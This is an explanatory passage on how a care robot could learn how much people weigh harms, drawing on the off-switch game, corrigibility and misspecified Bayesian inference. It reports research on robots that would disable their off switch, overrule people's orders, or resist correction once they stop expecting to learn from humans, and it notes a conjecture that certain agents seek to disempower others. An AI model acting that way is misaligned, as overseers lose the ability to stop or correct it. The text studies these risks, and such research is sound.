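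Putting everyone's harm function on an equal scale has some appeal because nobody can gain influence by exaggerating. But it treats a person who would lose a little as if she would lose as much as anyone else. The robot can't learn how to compare harms between people by watching each person more closely, because one person's choices show only how she weighs her own concerns against one another. Someone has to decide how to weigh people against each other, and for robots in hospitals or public places that decision is partly political.

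The infant can't carry soup, press a stop button or compare outcomes, so he supplies no evidence, and the robot learns only how much his parents would give up to protect him. This is probably a good guide if the parents are attentive, but a poor one if they are neglectful. A designer who wants the robot to protect the infant regardless of how much his parents would give up has to add that concern to the candidate harm functions or the decision rule.

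The probability a robot gives to a value of h also differs from the share of families who have that value. If the robot gives h = 10 a probability of 0.396 for one family, more detours can raise that probability close to 1. If 40% of families have an h of 10, more data will only make the estimate of that percentage more precise. A robot that serves all of these families still needs a way to combine their interests, which pooled comparisons alone don't provide.

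### From impossibility to uncertainty

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that some conflicts between values have no satisfactory resolution. Systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as allocating scarce medical care, should therefore not have a single, certain objective function. His argument starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations. The simplest one compares four:

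- **A** is a population in which everyone is equally and extremely well off.
- **B** makes everyone in A slightly better off and adds a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't seem worse than A.
- **C** has as many people as B, all equally well off at a level slightly above that of the people added in B. Since C removes the inequality, it seems at least as good as B.
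- **D** makes everyone in C slightly better off, so it seems better than C.

It follows that D is better than A. But D is a vast population with lives barely worth living, and many people believe that some population like A is at least as good as any population like D. No complete ranking can satisfy all four judgements.

Eckersley shows how much uncertainty the conflict requires. One approach leaves some comparisons undecided. At least two must be undecided, because if only one is, the other three together imply the wrong answer to it. The other approach assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating each judgement add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement has a 25% or higher probability of being violated. For a cycle of n judgements, that minimum is 1/n.

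Each ranking the robot gives a probability to still violates one of the judgements, so these results don't show that uncertainty resolves the conflict. If the robot can put its candidate harm functions on a common scale and minimises expected harm, it is using their weighted average. That average is a single function with a complete ranking, so it violates one of the judgements too. The benefit of uncertainty has to come from a different decision rule. Eckersley suggests taking the action most likely to be best if its lead over the next one is large enough, and otherwise asking for supervision. He accepts that any such rule will sometimes violate the judgements, but expects that it won't always violate the same one.

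A theorem of this kind also doesn't settle whether a correct ranking exists. A philosopher who is sure that D is better than A can reject the last judgement and have no uncertainty. Eckersley thinks it is irresponsible to build such an answer into a machine while people disagree so much. This is a good reason for a public system to be cautious, but it isn't evidence that the philosopher is wrong. Eckersley allows that a correct ranking may exist but be unknowable.

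The soup robot also doesn't affect who exists, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between aims such as freedom, fairness and well-being. He also conjectures that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, while an uncertain agent will do so only if those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture. One difficulty with the second is that money and computing power are useful under almost any objective, so an uncertain agent may also want to take them from others.

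### Incomplete preferences

A person has incomplete preferences if she considers neither of two options better but doesn't consider them equally good either. If the mother considered two routes exactly equal, she would choose whichever one was made ten seconds shorter, but that change wouldn't help her decide if she were torn between the infant's safety and an old man's hot dinner.

Benavoli and colleagues represent such a person with several utility functions. In the simplest version, she prefers one option to another only if it is better under all of them. In their account, when the functions disagree and a survey forces her to choose, she combines them with weights that vary from one occasion to the next, so her answers look like mistakes even though she is rational.

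Suppose the short way is 8 units worse for safety and the long way is 2 units worse for promptness. If w is the weight on safety, she chooses the long way when 8w > 2(1 − w), or w > 0.2. If w varies around 0.2, she picks each route about half the time. A robot that assumes a single cost function will conclude that h is about 2 and that the choice hardly matters to her, even though she has a great deal at stake on both sides.

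A remedy is to let people answer that they can't choose. In one simulated example by Benavoli and colleagues, a program recovered the shape of a simulated person's two hidden utility functions from 100 choices in which the person could keep both options.

The robot still has to do something when it can't compare its options. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that incomplete preferences only postpone the problem, because when the system acts it must use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. This is true, but incomplete preferences still help. The robot can rule out any route that is worse in every respect, such as a winding 4-minute route that also passes the infant. And if it chooses arbitrarily, at least it doesn't treat that choice as what the family wanted.

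### Harms that no benefit can outweigh

Ordinary utility functions are Archimedean, which means enough small benefits can outweigh any loss. If scalding the infant is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, then saving one minute on each of 10,001 deliveries outweighs one scald. Some people think no amount of saved time could outweigh it.

A lexical priority expresses this view. The robot first compares options by the more important concern, and considers the next one only if the options are tied. Benavoli and colleagues apply the idea to instructions to shut down. If obeying the instruction is worth 100 points and each task is worth 10, a robot that could finish 11 more tasks by ignoring the instruction would ignore it. Giving an infinite bonus for obeying doesn't solve this, because infinity plus 10 is no larger than infinity plus 5, so the robot could no longer tell good work from bad. With a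 lexical priority, it obeys first and then does its tasks as well as it can.

This works well when an instruction is clear and easy to obey, but preventing physical harm is rarely so simple. As Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge, a strict rule against killing might forbid a robot to drive, because every car journey carries some risk of death. A soup robot that gave lexical priority to preventing scalds would accept an hour's detour to reduce the risk from two in a billion to one in a billion. Two routes would almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the lower priority would hardly ever affect the robot's choice. A robot that gave even a small probability to a lexical candidate would also face an extreme version of the one-in-a-million problem, because no finite harm could outweigh that candidate's top-priority harm in an average.

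Not harming people may instead be a constraint on what the robot itself does. In medical ethics, non-maleficence is the principle that doctors should do no harm, and on a strict reading it forbids killing one patient to save five. Giving lexical priority to minimizing harm doesn't forbid such trades. Suppose a robot could prevent two other robots from each scalding a child, but only by scalding one child itself. It should do so if its highest priority is to have as few scalded children as possible, but the constraint forbids it.

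Designers can imitate a constraint with a function that counts only the harm the agent causes. Ecoffet and Lehman did this for deontology, and in one test their function scored pushing the man onto the track at −4, diverting the trolley at −1 and doing nothing at 0. But if the agent averages this function with a utilitarian one, enough people on the track will outweigh the −4, and someone who believes in the constraint would say that no number of people could justify pushing the man.

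A constraint has the advantage of not needing an exchange rate between scalds and minutes. If the limit on the risk of a scald is 1 in 10,000 and passing close carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, the robot must avoid the short way whatever h is. Somebody still has to choose the limit and define harm, and harm is hard to define when a surgeon's incision is both an injury and the treatment. If every action exceeds the limit, the robot also needs a cost function to find the least bad one.

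### Whether there is a true function to find

Bayes' rule doesn't require a true harm function. Given enough evidence, the posterior usually concentrates on the candidates that best predict what people do. But a function that predicts the mother's choices may not determine what the robot ought to do, and philosophers disagree about what would connect her choices to the robot's obligations.

On a realist view, there are facts about harm that hold whatever anyone thinks. People's choices are then evidence of those facts, but the evidence may be unreliable, and a whole society can be wrong. The robot needs to know how reliable the choices are, but it can't learn this from the choices themselves. Spizzirri appeals here to David Hume's point that facts alone never imply what ought to be the case. The same choice may express a deep conviction, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding.

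Another answer is that the true function is the one people would endorse if they were well informed and had thought carefully. This explains why the robot should discount the evidence when parents walk past the cot, wrongly believing it is safe. It also ties the function to what people actually want, which realism may not. However, the same person might reach different conclusions after careful thought, depending on which arguments she met first. The robot also never observes her idealised preferences, so its observation model needs an assumption about how far her choices are from them.

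Constructivists hold that people create the standard by working it out together. The parents may never have compared the risk of a scald with minutes of delay before the robot asks. They might settle on an h of 10 if it first asks about burns, but on 1 if it first asks about cold dinners, and neither answer would be a mistake. The posterior would be a forecast of what the parents will decide, and the robot's questions would influence that decision. This view gives the robot a reason never to treat its posterior as final.

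All three answers can allow for a single cost function, but Spizzirri disputes that there is one. He draws on Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, spreading probability over weightings is a mistake, because there is no right weighting to discover. Uncertainty over utility functions also doesn't include uncertainty about whether one exists. The soup robot's three probabilities add up to 1 however badly all three candidates fit, and no evidence can move any of that probability to the possibility that there is no such function. Still, Spizzirri goes too far in saying that Berlin's critique shows the assumption of a utility function to be false, since Berlin's view is contested and cases like Rebecca's count against its strongest form.

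A designer could give the missing possibility some probability by adding a candidate with several utility functions and no fixed weights. People with a single cost function and ordinary noise waver when two options are almost equally good, but under the new candidate they may also waver when much is at stake on both sides. Evidence could therefore raise or lower the candidate's probability. But this candidate doesn't give each route a single cost, so the robot can't include it in an average and needs another rule for acting on that part of its belief.

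## When the robot should ask or defer

A robot that doesn't know h can ask a parent before it sets out. Under the original prior, a robot that doesn't ask takes the short way, at an expected cost of 2.3. If it knew h, it would still take the short way when h is 0 or 1, but it would take the long way when h is 10:

expected cost if the robot knows h = 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5

The difference, 0.8 minutes, is the value of information, meaning how much the expected loss falls if the robot learns something before it acts. The robot should ask when the loss to the parent from being interrupted is smaller than that. The whole gain comes from the one case in ten where the answer changes the route and avoids a loss of 8 minutes.

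A question has no value if no answer would change what the robot does. For example, if the long way took 12 minutes, the robot would take the short way whatever h was. More evidence can make a question more valuable. After the mother's single detour, knowing h is worth 0.89 minutes, because the robot now takes the long way and would often be wasting time. If she had walked past the cot instead, knowing h would be worth about 0.02 seconds.

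Asking about remote dangers also leads to a smaller expected loss than always avoiding them. With the extra candidate h = 1,000,000, which has a probability of one in a million, the robot takes the long way and loses 3 minutes. Knowing h would still reduce the expected loss to about 1.5 minutes, so asking is worthwhile if it takes less than about 1.5 minutes.

These figures assume a perfect answer and a single trip. If the robot only asks which way the mother prefers, and her answer is noisily rational with β = 1, the question is worth 0.58 minutes. But an answer that stays valid for a month of soup deliveries is worth far more than one the robot uses once.

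### Choosing a question

Many programs choose the question with the highest expected information gain, as active inverse reward design does. Information gain is the average fall in the robot's uncertainty, measured in bits, where one bit is what a person learns from the toss of a fair coin. The robot could instead choose the question that most improves its decision. The two rules can disagree, as three questions with truthful answers show:

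| Question | Information gain | Fall in expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is passing close completely harmless? | 0.97 bits | 0.5 minutes |
| Is passing close exactly as bad as 1 minute of delay? | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| Is passing close worse than a 6-minute route? | 0.47 bits | 0.8 minutes |

A robot seeking information would ask the first question. The last question is better for this trip because it separates h = 10 from the other candidates, which is the only distinction that affects the route. The middle question is useless here, although it provides almost twice as much information as the last.

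Information gain is still useful, for example, when a robot will later work in a house where the detour takes half a minute and it will need to know whether h is 0 or 1. It is also easier to compute, because the program doesn't have to find the best plan after every possible answer. But it gives no special weight to severe harms, so a designer who uses it for safety should check that the questions concern choices where a mistake would matter.

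### Choosing the form of feedback

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies a robot that chooses which situations to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. The robot learns a penalty for side effects that its reward function leaves out, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. It starts by assuming that none of its actions have side effects.

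The robot groups similar situations and asks about at least one from each group. It asks more about groups where earlier feedback showed its predictions were wrong. It can ask the person to approve an action, correct it, choose the safer of two actions or demonstrate a safe one. It can also track her gaze, or ask her to rate how severe a side effect is when she rejects or corrects an action. A classifier then learns to predict whether an action has no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, which carry penalties of 0, 5 and 10 respectively.

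For each feedback format, the robot estimates how likely the person is to respond and how much effort a response takes. Suppose a parent answers 90% of yes-or-no questions, with an effort of 1 per answer, but gives only 30% of requested demonstrations, with an effort of 3 per demonstration. Dividing probability by effort gives 0.9 for the question and 0.1 for the demonstration, so a demonstration would have to be nine times as useful to match a question. The robot also gives a bonus to formats it has rarely used.

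The published formula also divides by information gain, which would penalise informative formats and contradicts the description in the text. The quantity in the formula may instead measure the mismatch that remains after the robot has learned from the feedback, in which case a small value would be a good sign.

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated tasks. In one, a robot crosses a city where driving over grass is a mild side effect and driving over grass with puddles is a severe one. The table gives the average cost of completing this task and another in which a robot pushes a box, not counting penalties for side effects:

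| Robot | City navigation | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 39.8 |
| Chooses formats by information gain and the person's estimated reliability | 40.1 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive method | 49.2 | 46.2 |
| Knows the true penalties | 51.4 | 44.6 |

The higher costs result largely from avoiding damage. Charts of the penalties show that the adaptive method did at least as well as the other ways of choosing questions. However, its navigation cost is uncertain, with a standard error of 13.7.

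Corrections worked well on their own, but somebody had to watch the robot constantly. Combining formats generally helped, though demonstrations were more useful before corrections in the box task and after them in the vase task.

The study had no human participants. It assumed that any feedback was immediate and accurate, and that a person's willingness to respond never changed, although a parent who is happy to answer questions at noon may not want to at three in the morning.

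### The off-switch game

An assistance game is a model in which a human and a robot share the human's objective, but only the human knows what it is. The robot learns from her actions, and she may choose an action partly to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell calls the basic version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot instead treats her as if she were acting alone.

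*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to show when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan that would give the person a utility of U, which may be negative. It can carry out the plan without asking her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the plan and wait while she decides whether to allow it.

If she always decides correctly, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Compared with the better of the robot's other options, waiting is therefore worth:

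value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's belief. The value is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero.

In the soup example, suppose the robot plans to take the short way and the mother has a button that sends it the long way instead. The short way then has a U of 2, 1 or −8, depending on h. On average, acting alone is worth 0.7 and deferring is worth 1.5, so deferring gains 0.8. This gain equals the value of knowing h, because her decision shows whether U is positive, which is all the robot needs to know to choose a route.

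The gain from deferring depends on how unsure the robot is. If its belief about U is a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the gain is about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 1, the gain falls to 0.08, and if the average also rises to 3, it falls to about 0.0004.

The robot must also believe that her decision depends on U. If she pressed the button at random, waiting would give a mixture of U and 0, which can't beat the larger of the two. So a robot may reasonably accept a person's decision to stop it but protect itself from lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Soares and colleagues, who tried to adjust a robot's utility function so that the robot would accept being switched off. At best, that approach made the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

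A robot that knew the human's values perfectly could still have a reason to defer if she knew a fact that it didn't. For example, the mother may have just moved the infant's cot into the hall.

### People who make mistakes

Now suppose the mother makes the wrong decision with a fixed probability ε, however much is at stake. Deferring is then worth:

(1 − ε) × (0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1) − ε × 0.1 × 8 = 1.5 − 2.3ε

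Acting alone is still worth 0.7, so it is better than deferring when the mother's error rate ε is above about 35%. That limit allows her many mistakes, but it depends on what the robot believes. If the robot has once seen her carry soup past the cot, it is nearly sure that the short way is fine, and it will defer only if she makes fewer than about one mistake in 5,000 decisions.

The gain from deferring also depends on when she makes mistakes. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she makes the wrong decision about 15% of the time on average, but almost never when h is 10, and deferring gains 0.58. If she were wrong 15% of the time whatever the value of h, deferring would gain only about 0.45, because some of her mistakes would expose the infant to serious harm.

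Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give him an off switch. They proved that a robot with no uncertainty about U has reason to defer only if the human never makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite danger, that a robot with too much uncertainty will defer so often that it is of little use.

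Human error also gives a robot a reason to disobey orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modelled a person who repeatedly gives orders to a robot that can obey or disobey. The robot treats each order as evidence about her values and takes the action with the highest expected reward. They proved that, if its model is right, this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. As it learns, it comes closer to following her orders only when they are right.

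The soup robot can reach that point after only two observations. Suppose the mother has once walked past the cot with soup and now orders the robot to take the long way. With β at 1, the two observations give h = 10 a probability of about 0.0003. The short way has an expected cost of about 1.5, so the robot treats her order as a slip and walks past the infant. The robot is wrong to do this if she took her earlier walk without thinking, or if the cot was empty at the time.

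Milli and colleagues accept this danger and recommend that designers err on the side of obedience. One way is to have the robot act on its maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior. They proved that such a robot obeys a noisily rational person's first order whenever any robot acting on an estimate of her values would, while a robot using the posterior average may disobey it. For instance, if the prior probability of h = 10 were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the soup robot would overrule the mother's first order to take the long way, but the maximum-likelihood robot would obey it. The maximum-likelihood robot also becomes less obedient as it receives more orders.

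### A wrong belief and a finished one

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's belief is reasonable. Suppose the designer listed only h = 0 and h = 1, with probabilities of two thirds and one third, but the mother's h is 10. The robot believes U is either 2 or 1, so it expects to gain nothing by waiting. If it thinks she might make even an occasional mistake, it has a reason to disable her button, even though she needs it in this case.

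Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in 2018. People want an off switch as a last resort for when everything else has failed, including the robot's beliefs, so it should work even when those beliefs are wrong.

Stuart Russell, who co-developed the off-switch game, suggests that a robot should never give any possibility a probability of zero. It could start with simple candidates and add others when the first ones explain people's behaviour badly. This would help, but a very small probability may not be enough. If the designer gave h = 10 a probability of one in a million, the robot would defer only to a mother who made fewer than about 5 mistakes in a million decisions. A switch that cuts the power whatever the robot believes would be safer, provided the robot can't disable it.

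Another objection is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, calls the problem of fully updated deference. A robot defers because it expects to learn something from the human. Once it can learn nothing more from her decisions, it will act on its average cost function as if someone had written that function down, and it may resist being switched off for the same reasons as any other robot with a fixed objective. This can happen while the robot is still uncertain. For example, if the parents have no settled view about h, asking them more questions may not help.

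The usual reply to this objection is good only if the robot's inference has worked. The reply is that a robot with a sound prior and observation model would by then know what people want, including that they don't want to be hurt. Its remaining uncertainty would do little damage, and people would have little left to correct with the off switch. But if the inference has gone wrong, the robot may be just as confident, and it will no longer accept correction. The objection therefore shows that uncertainty can't be the only reason a robot accepts correction.

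In practice, a robot may never finish learning, because people change their minds. Parents who feared scalds when their child was a baby may worry less when he is twelve. A robot whose model allows for such changes has reason to keep asking, though this depends on the model being right about how people change.

### Deferring after learning from choices

In the original off-switch game, the robot starts with a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the robot forms that belief. The human first sends a message consisting of choices she has made between options. The robot uses these choices to compute a posterior over her utility function, then decides whether to try something new, keep the status quo or defer to her.

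They use risotto as an example. The human makes noisy choices between recipes with different amounts of butter, and the robot proposes a new one. The best decision for the robot depends on both players:

| | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human makes no mistakes | Deferring is as good as anything else | Deferring is always best |
| Human makes mistakes | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the gain from her knowledge outweighs her mistakes |

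Benavoli and colleagues conclude that, if people make mistakes, a robot must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, as the last cell shows. They reach a similar conclusion for a person who can't tell apart options that are close in value, and for one with several competing utility functions. They also count any decision not to defer as disabling the switch, which is a strong reading because a robot that doesn't stop to ask may still have a working switch.

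Messages can also carry a penalty. If the robot has no uncertainty and deferring carries any penalty, it won't defer even to a perfect human. Benavoli and colleagues infer that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for communicating. But interruptions take up people's time, and a robot that ignored this would ask about every bowl of soup. If each interruption counts as a loss of half a minute, the soup robot's gain from asking a perfectly reliable mother falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

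In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices in each, a robot that kept only its single most probable estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three robots that kept a posterior, each computed in a different way, sometimes deferred and made similar decisions. The first robot's result follows directly from the theorem, so it illustrates the theorem but isn't independent evidence. It also doesn't conflict with the finding that a maximum-likelihood robot is obedient at first. The maximum-likelihood robot has already received an order and lost nothing by hearing it, whereas the first robot in these simulations must decide whether to wait for the human's decision.

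The analysis assumes that both players know the prior from which the human's utility function is drawn. Benavoli and colleagues say this assumption is unlikely to hold in real applications, and they leave the effect of other priors to future work.

### Teaching with a single action

Two papers from July 2026 return to the wider assistance game, in which the human's actions both get work done and carry information. Neither paper's model includes an off switch.

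In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) call a robot "corrigible" if a person can redirect it with one action, and ask when this is possible. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and each have one more to place. The person wants either shape A, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top.

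Suppose she wants A and puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone expects someone who wanted B to do the same half the time. If its prior probability for A was b, its posterior is 2b/(1 + b), even if she never makes mistakes. When b is 0.2, the posterior is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and builds B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again builds B. She can't get shape A with either move if b is below one third.

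The robot can resolve this by assuming that she is trying to inform it. If she wanted B, she would put her block on top, because that move fits only B. A block at the side must therefore mean A, whatever the prior was. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy when each goal has its own signal and sending the signal carries no penalty. Their algorithm checks both conditions, and its running time grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

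The proof takes the limit in which the human makes no mistakes, and it assumes that she picks her signals by the reasoning the robot attributes to her. A person who wants B but isn't thinking about signals might put her block at the side half the time. When she did, the new robot would be certain that she wanted A and would build the wrong shape. With b below one third, the robot that treated her as acting alone would have built B either way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a more responsive robot still gives people more control, but they support this only with calculations for this two-shape game and did not test it with human participants. Hadfield-Menell similarly warns that strategies in which the human uses her actions purely as a code can be optimal, but can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the actions differently from how she encoded them.

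### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the human and the assistant develop their code through practice. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The paper compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight.

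Finding this pair by trying every possibility is impractical, since 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player already give about 30 billion pairs. The researchers found a faster method that uses diminishing returns, meaning that an extra way of combining the two players' actions adds less when they already have many others. Their algorithms run in reasonable time and guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best pair's total reward, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false.

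The human's algorithm changes strategy rarely to give the assistant time to catch up, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when she does change. Ignoring logarithmic factors, making the average shortfall ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds, or only 100 times as many if the players agree on a code before they start.

The model lets the human's preference change from round to round, but the sequence of preferences must be fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a parent who becomes more cautious because of something the robot did. It also requires the human to follow the prescribed algorithm, which real people are unlikely to do.

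For a robot meant to avoid harm, the most troublesome assumption is that the assistant sees the reward after every round. The soup robot can't observe how bad each delivery was for the family. The guarantee also covers only total reward, so a robot could meet it over thousands of deliveries and still scald the infant in one, perhaps while trying out a route to learn its reward.

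## How the belief can settle on the wrong function

The robot's choice of route, its questions and its willingness to defer all depend on its belief about h, and Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that this belief will be correct. The evidence may fit several candidate functions equally well, the true function may not be among the candidates, or the robot's model of how a person's behaviour reflects her values may be wrong. More data of the same type solves none of these problems and can make the robot more certain of a wrong answer.

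### Values and mistakes that fit the same behaviour

Suppose the mother never makes a mistake and always takes the long way. The robot can infer that her h is more than 2, but it can't learn from more trips whether h is 3 or 10. The difference doesn't matter in this house, but in one where the long way takes 6 minutes, the robot should take the short way if h is 3 and the long way if h is 10. An ambiguity that is harmless for one decision, in the sense Skalse and colleagues describe, can therefore matter for another.

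Watching the mother in several houses would narrow down h if she always chose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a worse ambiguity when the robot doesn't know how rational she is. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The robot sees only the behaviour. Even if it could predict everything the mother will ever do, every reward function would remain possible, because some planner would turn it into the same behaviour.

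The table gives four explanations for why a mother always takes the long way. The last three are versions of ones that Armstrong and Mindermann construct.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a robot serving her wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| To keep hot soup away from the infant | Sensibly, with some mistakes | Take the long way |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything |
| To do exactly what she does | She does what she wants most at each step | Copy her, including her mistakes |
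| To avoid doing what she does | She does what she wants least at each step | Avoid whatever she does |

Scientists usually choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. No explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because a short program can compute the behaviour from the explanation. The last three explanations are close to this minimum, since a program can build them from the behaviour in a few lines. The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it also specifies how far each of her decisions falls short of what she wants. Simplicity also can't separate a sensible explanation from its reverse, in which she wants the opposite and always chooses badly, because the reverse adds only two minus signs.

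The proofs assume a programming language that can express the basic steps briefly. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex remains a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined "sensible". Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples of intricate human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include every such detail.

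They also cite a proof that if every reward function is possible, then whatever the robot does, its loss under at least one of them is at least half the largest loss that any behaviour could cause.

However, people work out what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. The two researchers call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. The soup robot already uses one, that β is never negative. Without it, the robot couldn't distinguish the mother in the example from one with a β of −1 and the sign of every cost reversed. Ruling out the second mother seems safe, so the theorem is hardly a reason to give up on inference, but part of what the robot "learns" about harm does come from its designer.

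### When the true function is not a candidate

Suppose that the mother's h is 3 and that she is noisily rational with β = 1, as the robot assumes. The short way has a penalty of 4 and the long way a penalty of 3, so she takes the long way 73% of the time. The robot considers only h = 0, 1 and 10, under which she would take it 12%, 27% and 99.97% of the time. All three are wrong, but h = 1 fits best, because h = 10 makes her occasional walks past the cot almost impossible.

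After ten trips with seven detours, the robot gives h = 1 a probability of 0.988. After 20 trips with 15 detours, the probability is above 0.9999. The robot takes the short way, expecting a loss of 2 when the true loss is 4. Further trips make the robot more certain without reducing the error.

Statisticians have studied this behaviour for decades. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up within a particular set of candidates, even though none of them is true. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which it narrows to a single point, again without assuming that the model is right. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a very general class of models that the posterior concentrates near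 the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

divergence = sum over the options of (true probability × log(true probability / predicted probability))

For this mother, the divergence is 1.01 for h = 0, 0.46 for h = 1 and 1.57 for h = 10. An average trip therefore multiplies the odds of h = 1 against h = 10 by about 3. The divergence measures how well a candidate predicts her choices, which may have little to do with how much harm the robot does by acting on that candidate.

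Berk also found that the set may contain several candidates and that the posterior may never settle on one. If the mother's h were about 3.77, h = 1 and h = 10 would fit equally well. Each walk past the cot would count against h = 10 about as much as six detours would count for it, and the robot would swing between being almost certain that h is 1 and almost certain that it is 10.

A robot's own actions can also affect the data it gets. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study learners who act, observe the consequences and update a possibly wrong model. They note that the learners' actions sometimes never settle. For example, the parents might complain about cold soup whenever the robot takes the long way and stand guard over the cot whenever it takes the short way, so each route produces evidence for taking the other.

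### Noticing that nothing fits

Ordinary Bayesian inference compares the candidates with one another but doesn't test whether any of them explains the person's behaviour well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) adds this test by treating β as unknown. The robot infers a high β if some candidate makes the person's behaviour look nearly optimal, and a low β if her behaviour looks random under every candidate. When β is 0, all behaviour is equally probable under every candidate, so the robot's belief about the candidates stays at the prior.

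In the first test, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, the robot's belief stayed spread across all the candidate weights at the lowest values of β.

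The check failed when an unknown feature happened to correlate with a known one. From a different starting position, some movements that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. The robot then concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues needed a faster calculation, so the robot compares a person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so a mostly sideways push that happens to lower it suggests that the person had something else in mind. The robot then scales its update by the probability that its features explain the push. To estimate this probability, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 more people whose intentions they knew. The inferred β was significantly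 higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017).

A third group of 12 people then corrected a moving robot that was carrying a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In two of the four tasks the robot had a feature for the fault, and in the other two it didn't. Each person worked with one version of the robot that used a fixed β and another that estimated it:

| Measure | Fault the robot had a feature for | Fault it had no feature for |
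|---|---|---|
| Regret, the gap between the features of the desired and actual movement | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with an estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights wandered during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less with an estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

In a survey, participants said the version with an estimated β made fewer unwanted changes to its behaviour (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, because ignoring a correction prevents the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it the missing feature.

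Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification, or discard the correction and carry on. Discarding it seems a poor default for a robot that is supposed to avoid harm. If the infant's father shoves the robot and the robot can't explain why, the shove may be its only evidence of a danger that none of its features represent.

The method also requires calibration with pushes whose purpose the researchers know. A more flexible hypothesis space is more likely to contain a wrong candidate that explains any single correction, so the robot needs more varied data to detect a problem.

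### Misjudging how reliable a person is

Even with the right candidates, the robot can go wrong if its model of the person is wrong. Its reaction to the mother's single detour depends on the value of β that the designer chose:

| Assumed β | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 10 | Expected cost of the short way | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.284 | 0.320 | 0.396 | 5.28 | Long way |
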